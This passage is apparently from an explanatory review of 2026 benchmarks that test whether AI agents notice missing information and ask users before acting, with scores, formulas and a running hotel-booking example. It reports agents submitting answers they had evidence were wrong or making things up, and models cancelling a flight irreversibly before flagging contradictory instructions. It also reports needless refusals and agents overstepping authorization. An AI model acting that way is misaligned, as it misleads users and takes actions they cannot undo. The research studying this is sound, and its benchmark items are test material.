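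The searches scored 0.15 and the final recommendations 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the users and 1 means each result clearly suited its own user. In an exploratory analysis, agents looked into the same broad question for both users in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they often divided their searches differently. The judges could not reach a clear reading for more than a third of the final comparisons. When Liu and colleagues counted only the 55 pairs with clear readings at both stages, the scores were almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.83.

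The agents had information about each user from the start, so the study doesn't show how they handle missing information or whether asking would help. It does show that agents can run similar searches and still make recommendations that depend heavily on who they think the user is. Where the judges could compare drafts with final reports, the recommendation often kept its general direction even after substantial rewriting, so later editing may not remove a wrong assumption.

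Ana's agent might compare forty hotels and recommend one near the airport because it assumed she cared most about a short journey. Its search history wouldn't show that assumption, because the agent would have compared the same hotels whatever it believed about her. To let her correct the assumption, the agent should state it beside the recommendation and name the hotel it would have chosen if she preferred to be in the center.

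## What tests show about how well agents choose

Most tests of whether agents know when to ask start with a task that agents can already do. Researchers remove something from the instructions, give the agent a way to ask for it, and score both the finished work and the questions. For a task like Ana's, they could write a complete request for ten guests, delete the number of guests, and have a simulated user supply it if the agent asks.

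Tests often compare an agent's performance under three conditions: the complete request, the incomplete request with no way to ask, and the incomplete request with a way to ask. The difference between the first two shows how much the missing information matters, and the third shows how much of the loss the agent recovers when it can ask. If an agent does well with the complete request but badly when it has to ask, it can do the task but has trouble noticing the gap, asking about it or using the answer.

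### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. They put three to five gaps, which they call blockers, into each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42 percent were missing facts, 36 percent were ambiguous requests and 22 percent were contradictions. One database task, for example, requires a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick.

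Most of the blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests but no access to the databases, it found 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 63 percent when it could explore them.

A language model played the person the agent could ask. It gave the exact answer if a question was about a blocker, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The researchers scored the questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of blockers the agent asked about:

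Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and uncovers four of them, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8 percent. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5 percent. A simple average of recall and precision would be 44 percent, which would reward the agent for asking about everything.

The table shows the results from April 2026. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

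| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 87% | 5% | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, databases | 86% | 17% | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 34% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 69% | 26% | 36% |
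| GPT-5.4-Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 61% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 28% | 36% | 28% |

The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four blockers. Gemini asked an average of 6.6, more than half of them irrelevant. Claude sometimes noticed a problem but didn't act on it. The researchers identified 20 database runs in which Claude could ask for help but pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

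The pass rates make the models' judgment look worse than the recall figures do, because an agent that misses one blocker fails the whole attempt. If an agent has a 62 percent chance of finding each of four blockers, and these chances are independent, it finds all four in 15 percent of attempts. Its chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts is 38 percent, which is also Claude's pass rate on the database tasks.

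The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks of one type. It earned 0.3 points for a question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. Its precision, recall and pass rate all improved on 30 new tasks of each type. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other type, so it had learned more than facts about one field. But with only 30 tasks of each type, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

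These rewards encourage many questions. In a task with four blockers, finding another blocker adds 0.3 points plus a quarter of the final point. A question therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of being relevant. A designer whose users are busy would need a larger penalty.

### Which gaps are worth a question

An agent's questions can all be relevant and still not be needed. LHAW, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, addresses this by checking what happens when nobody supplies the missing information. The researchers deleted one or two details from tasks involving office work, software repair and a variety of online tools. Agents then attempted each new version several times, and the researchers sorted 285 versions by the results:

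- **Outcome-critical** (121 versions): every attempt failed.
- **Divergent** (94 versions): some attempts succeeded, and the results varied.
- **Benign** (70 versions): the agents reliably succeeded anyway.

They discarded versions that the deletion had turned into a different but valid task, such as listing all users instead of those aged 18 to 34. In Ana's task, the guest list would probably be outcome-critical and the hotel benign.

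The next table covers the 100 online-tool tasks. It averages the pass rates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, again with three attempts per task.

| Type of gap | Complete request | Incomplete, no way to ask | Incomplete, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

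The 10 percent is low by design, because the researchers classified a gap as outcome-critical only if agents failed without the information. Being able to ask helped a great deal with outcome-critical gaps but made no difference, on average, with benign ones. GPT-5.2's score on the benign versions even fell from 95 to 85 percent, though that is a difference of only two tasks out of 20.

The benefit of being able to ask also depended on whether a model did so. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs, and its pass rate stayed at 79 percent.

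Vague wording caused more failures than missing details. Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6 percent of the office tasks when the researchers deleted a detail, and 19.2 percent when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file" or "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that agents often guess confidently when a phrase is vague, but ask when a detail is obviously missing. Ana's phrase "my team" could also lead an agent to guess.

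The researchers then varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. In this table, progress is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached. It was 39.3 percent when the agent could not ask.

| What the researchers told the agent | Questions in 300 runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 62.6% |
| The user is waiting beside you to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
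| The user is busy but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |

The agent asked fewer questions when the user seemed busy, and its work suffered. It also took the type of gap into account. It averaged about one question per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was very busy. A sentence about the user's availability is therefore an easy way to adjust how often an agent asks, at least with this model.

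### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

An agent can score well on incomplete requests by always asking, so a test also needs complete ones. Ambig-SWE, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, includes both. They had a language model shorten 500 bug reports and gave the full reports to a simulated user. Agents fixed up to 74 percent more bugs when they were required to ask the user questions than when they worked from the shortened reports alone.

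When asking was optional, the agents almost never asked unless encouraged to. The table shows the results when the researchers mixed full and shortened reports and told the agents that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Correct decisions | Asked about a full report | Did not ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 36% | 10% |
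| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that always asks and one that never asks would each make the correct decision half the time. Llama came close to always asking, and Qwen never asked. Accuracy also depended on the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 74 percent of the time when the researchers told it only that it could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, at 84 percent, when they moderately encouraged it to ask.

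These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the shortened reports were unusually bare. Real incomplete reports more often contain error messages or code snippets, which could make their gaps harder to spot.

Training can improve this judgment. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions in the IN3 collection. Across vague and complete instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95 percent of the time. Some other methods questioned vague instructions about as often but were less accurate overall, presumably because they also questioned complete ones.

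*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) made the comparison stricter by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 pairs consists of a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one in which a single change makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores 0, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25 percent.

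Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 59.5 and 59.4 percent of pairs. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5 percent. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have carried out, compared with 76.5 percent for Claude. Claude held back in 79.0 percent of the other tasks, compared with 65.4 percent for Gemini. A designer would prefer Claude's pattern for an agent that can spend money and Gemini's for one that only drafts documents. Across all the models, the averages were 80.6 percent for acting and 59.1 percent for holding back.

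Some agents stopped too late. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing this out. Such cases made up only 2.6 percent of the runs in which the agent should have held back, but they are serious because by the time the agent reports that it has stopped, it has already done something it can't undo. Ana's agent would make this mistake if it released one hotel before confirming that another had rooms.

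The agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of those cases, compared with 61.8 percent of cases that required only a report. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in software operations.

### Several gaps and extra reasoning

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle more than one gap in *ClarifyCodeBench*. They deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote down the question that would recover each detail. For example, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B unless the problem specifies which. The model could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds.

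The main score rewards finding the right questions early:

score = [Σ hᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)] ÷ (the highest possible sum for that number of questions)

Here hᵢ is 1 if the model's i-th question matches a listed question it has not yet asked, and 0 otherwise. If a problem has one gap and the model finds it with its second question, the score is 1 ÷ log₂ 3, or 0.63. But a model that asks one good question about a problem with three gaps and then stops gets a perfect 1, so the researchers added a second score that falls when a model asks questions for too few or too many rounds.

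DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest main score, 0.30, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.29. GPT-5 scored 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12. Even GPT-5, which wrote the most correct programs, solved a smaller share of the incomplete problems when it could ask (41.1 percent) than of the complete ones (52.5 percent).

Finding every gap was much harder than finding one. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the right question on 27 percent of the problems with one gap, and asked both right questions on 8 percent of those with two. That is close to the 7 percent expected if the model had an independent 27 percent chance of finding each gap, though Fang and colleagues describe it as a sharp decline. The score may be lower only because the model has to succeed twice, as with the blockers in HiL-Bench, and not because a second gap makes the first harder to notice.

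The researchers also conclude that extra reasoning does little to help models ask, but they directly compared only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without it. With extra reasoning, the model solved slightly more of the complete problems (50.0 percent, up from 48.8) but fewer of the incomplete ones (34.3 percent, down from 38.2). It asked an average of 0.24 questions per problem instead of 0.29. A comparison on one model is weak evidence for a general rule, although AuthorizationBench also found that more reasoning barely changed how often agents overstepped.

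### Results from October 2026

Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the scores are poor estimates of what current agents can do. For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. The two GPT models were the most successful with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth when the instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. In those conditions, Sol finished the work within the rules in 17.0 percent of runs and Luna in 13.6 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ask2Decide tested the still newer GPT-6.1 Sol and also found that performance dropped sharply when the model had to ask for facts.

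Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the researchers estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same model and harness's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing, largely because agents rarely asked about them. The researchers assumed that the user's reply would restore everything that was missing, which is optimistic.

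How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of the incomplete or ambiguous runs in the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. Designers should therefore test the combination of model and harness that users will get, since a model's published score may come from a different harness.

### Gaps the agent should fill itself

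Elfeki and colleagues designed their tasks so that guessing would rarely work. They rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a limit of three retries, and kept a task only if models passed it no more than 5 percent of the time without asking. This makes failures easier to interpret, because an agent that doesn't ask can rarely pass by luck. But it also excludes the cases in which an agent would be right to fill the gap.

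Ana's choice of hotel could not appear in such a test. The researchers describe an agent that succeeds without asking as lucky. That is fair for their tasks, but not for an agent that picks a decent hotel from dozens. HiL-Bench penalizes irrelevant questions, but it can't show whether an agent recognizes a decision the user is happy to leave to it. An agent trained only on tasks like these might learn to ask Ana which hotel she wants, even when she would be happy to let it choose.

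The benign versions in LHAW come closer, since agents completed them without the missing detail, but success still meant matching the original task's requirements. Such a test might fail an agent that chose a different hotel Ana would like just as much. AgentAbstain leaves nothing out of the tasks that the agent should carry out, so those tasks can reveal needless refusals but not good guesses.

An agent can also appear to choose well because it already knows the missing details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in details about public software projects from its own knowledge, which may have inflated its results when it did not ask questions. An agent could not fill in private details, such as Ana's guest list, this way.

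### How simulated users differ from people

In HiL-Bench, LHAW, Ambig-SWE and ClarifyCodeBench, the simulated user replies immediately and has the correct information, whereas real users may be slow, vague or mistaken. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by comparing 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks. Both groups played the customers in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

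The simulated users tended to give all their information at the start, were more cooperative than people, and seldom expressed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without comment, while people would object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The researchers combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The human participants were also acting out written instructions, so people with plans of their own might differ even more from simulated users.

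Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulated user can change an agent's test results. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers also recruited people in four countries to try 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 39.0 percent of attempts at moderately difficult tasks, compared with 60 percent with simulated users. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded in 30.8 percent of attempts with people and none with simulated users. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because the researchers had selected tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and it might have succeeded at some of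 them in a sixth.

Averages can also hide differences between users. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of attempts by white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users also predicted results less accurately for the second group. A company that tests its agent only with simulated users may not discover that some customers get worse service.

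A more capable model does not necessarily simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues found this for most model families, and they cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues in which better assistants did not make better simulated users. Profiles of particular people may partly solve the problem, since simulated users given them agreed better with human evaluations in another 2025 study they cite, by Dou and colleagues.

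Simulated users can also be stricter than people. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user addresses only one blocker when a question covers two, and a very broad question counts as irrelevant. Ana could answer "Who is coming, and may I pay a deposit?" in one message, but an agent trained under HiL-Bench's rule would learn to interrupt her twice, once for each question.

### Charging for the user's time

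Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions but not relevant ones. An agent can get a perfect score even if it interrupts Ana five times with relevant questions, or asks each question an hour too late. Pu and colleagues report the improvement per question, but acknowledge that they did not measure the burden on the user.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how much user time the extra progress takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 142 more questions when the researchers told it the user was waiting than when they said the user was very busy. If each question takes the equivalent of four minutes, counting the interruption and the answer, those questions would take 568 minutes. Progress rose by 8.9 percentage points over 300 runs, equivalent to about 27 whole tasks, so each additional task's worth of progress would take about 21 minutes of the user's time. That is worthwhile for a task that would take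 the user an hour, but not for one that would take ten minutes.

The extra questions also become less useful. Telling the agent that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions and 2.3 points more progress than saying nothing about the user's time. By the same calculation, each additional task would take about 46 minutes.

The scoring in HiL-Bench and LHAW is also lenient because a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Ana gets only one attempt, and having the agent try again wouldn't cancel a bad booking. The number of successes required makes a large difference on AM-Bench, where DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9 percent of cases with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, but in all three in only 11.0 percent.

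### What a fair test would include

A fair test would mix situations that call for different responses, so that no single habit could do well in all of them. For a task like Ana's, it could include these:

| Situation | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | Ana names the guests, dates and hotel | Go ahead |
| Any sensible choice will do | The hotel | Choose one and report it |
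| A record has the answer | The spending limit | Look it up |
| Only the user knows | The contractors | Ask before booking their rooms |
| The agent lacks permission | The deposit | Get approval before paying |
| The user can't reply yet | The contractors, while Ana is in meetings | Hold refundable rooms and tell her |

The researchers could pair these situations as in AgentAbstain. In the last case, an agent would have to reserve the rooms if they were refundable and wait if they were not. The researchers would accept any hotel that suited Ana and give credit for a clearly stated assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* counts stated assumptions separately from asking and from failing to notice the gap.

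The score would then subtract the value of the time the user loses to interruptions, questions, delays and correcting mistakes. Since users value their time differently, researchers could publish results for several values. They should also report unauthorized actions separately, so that an agent can't offset an unapproved payment by asking fewer questions.

Most runs would still need simulated users, because people are expensive and slow. Some simulated users should give short, late or mistaken answers, and a sample of runs should use real people with their own plans. Ask2Decide has already adjusted its simulated operator to match how people replied. Researchers also need to keep some tasks private so that models can't learn the missing details from published copies, as Elfeki and colleagues do with 100 of their 300.
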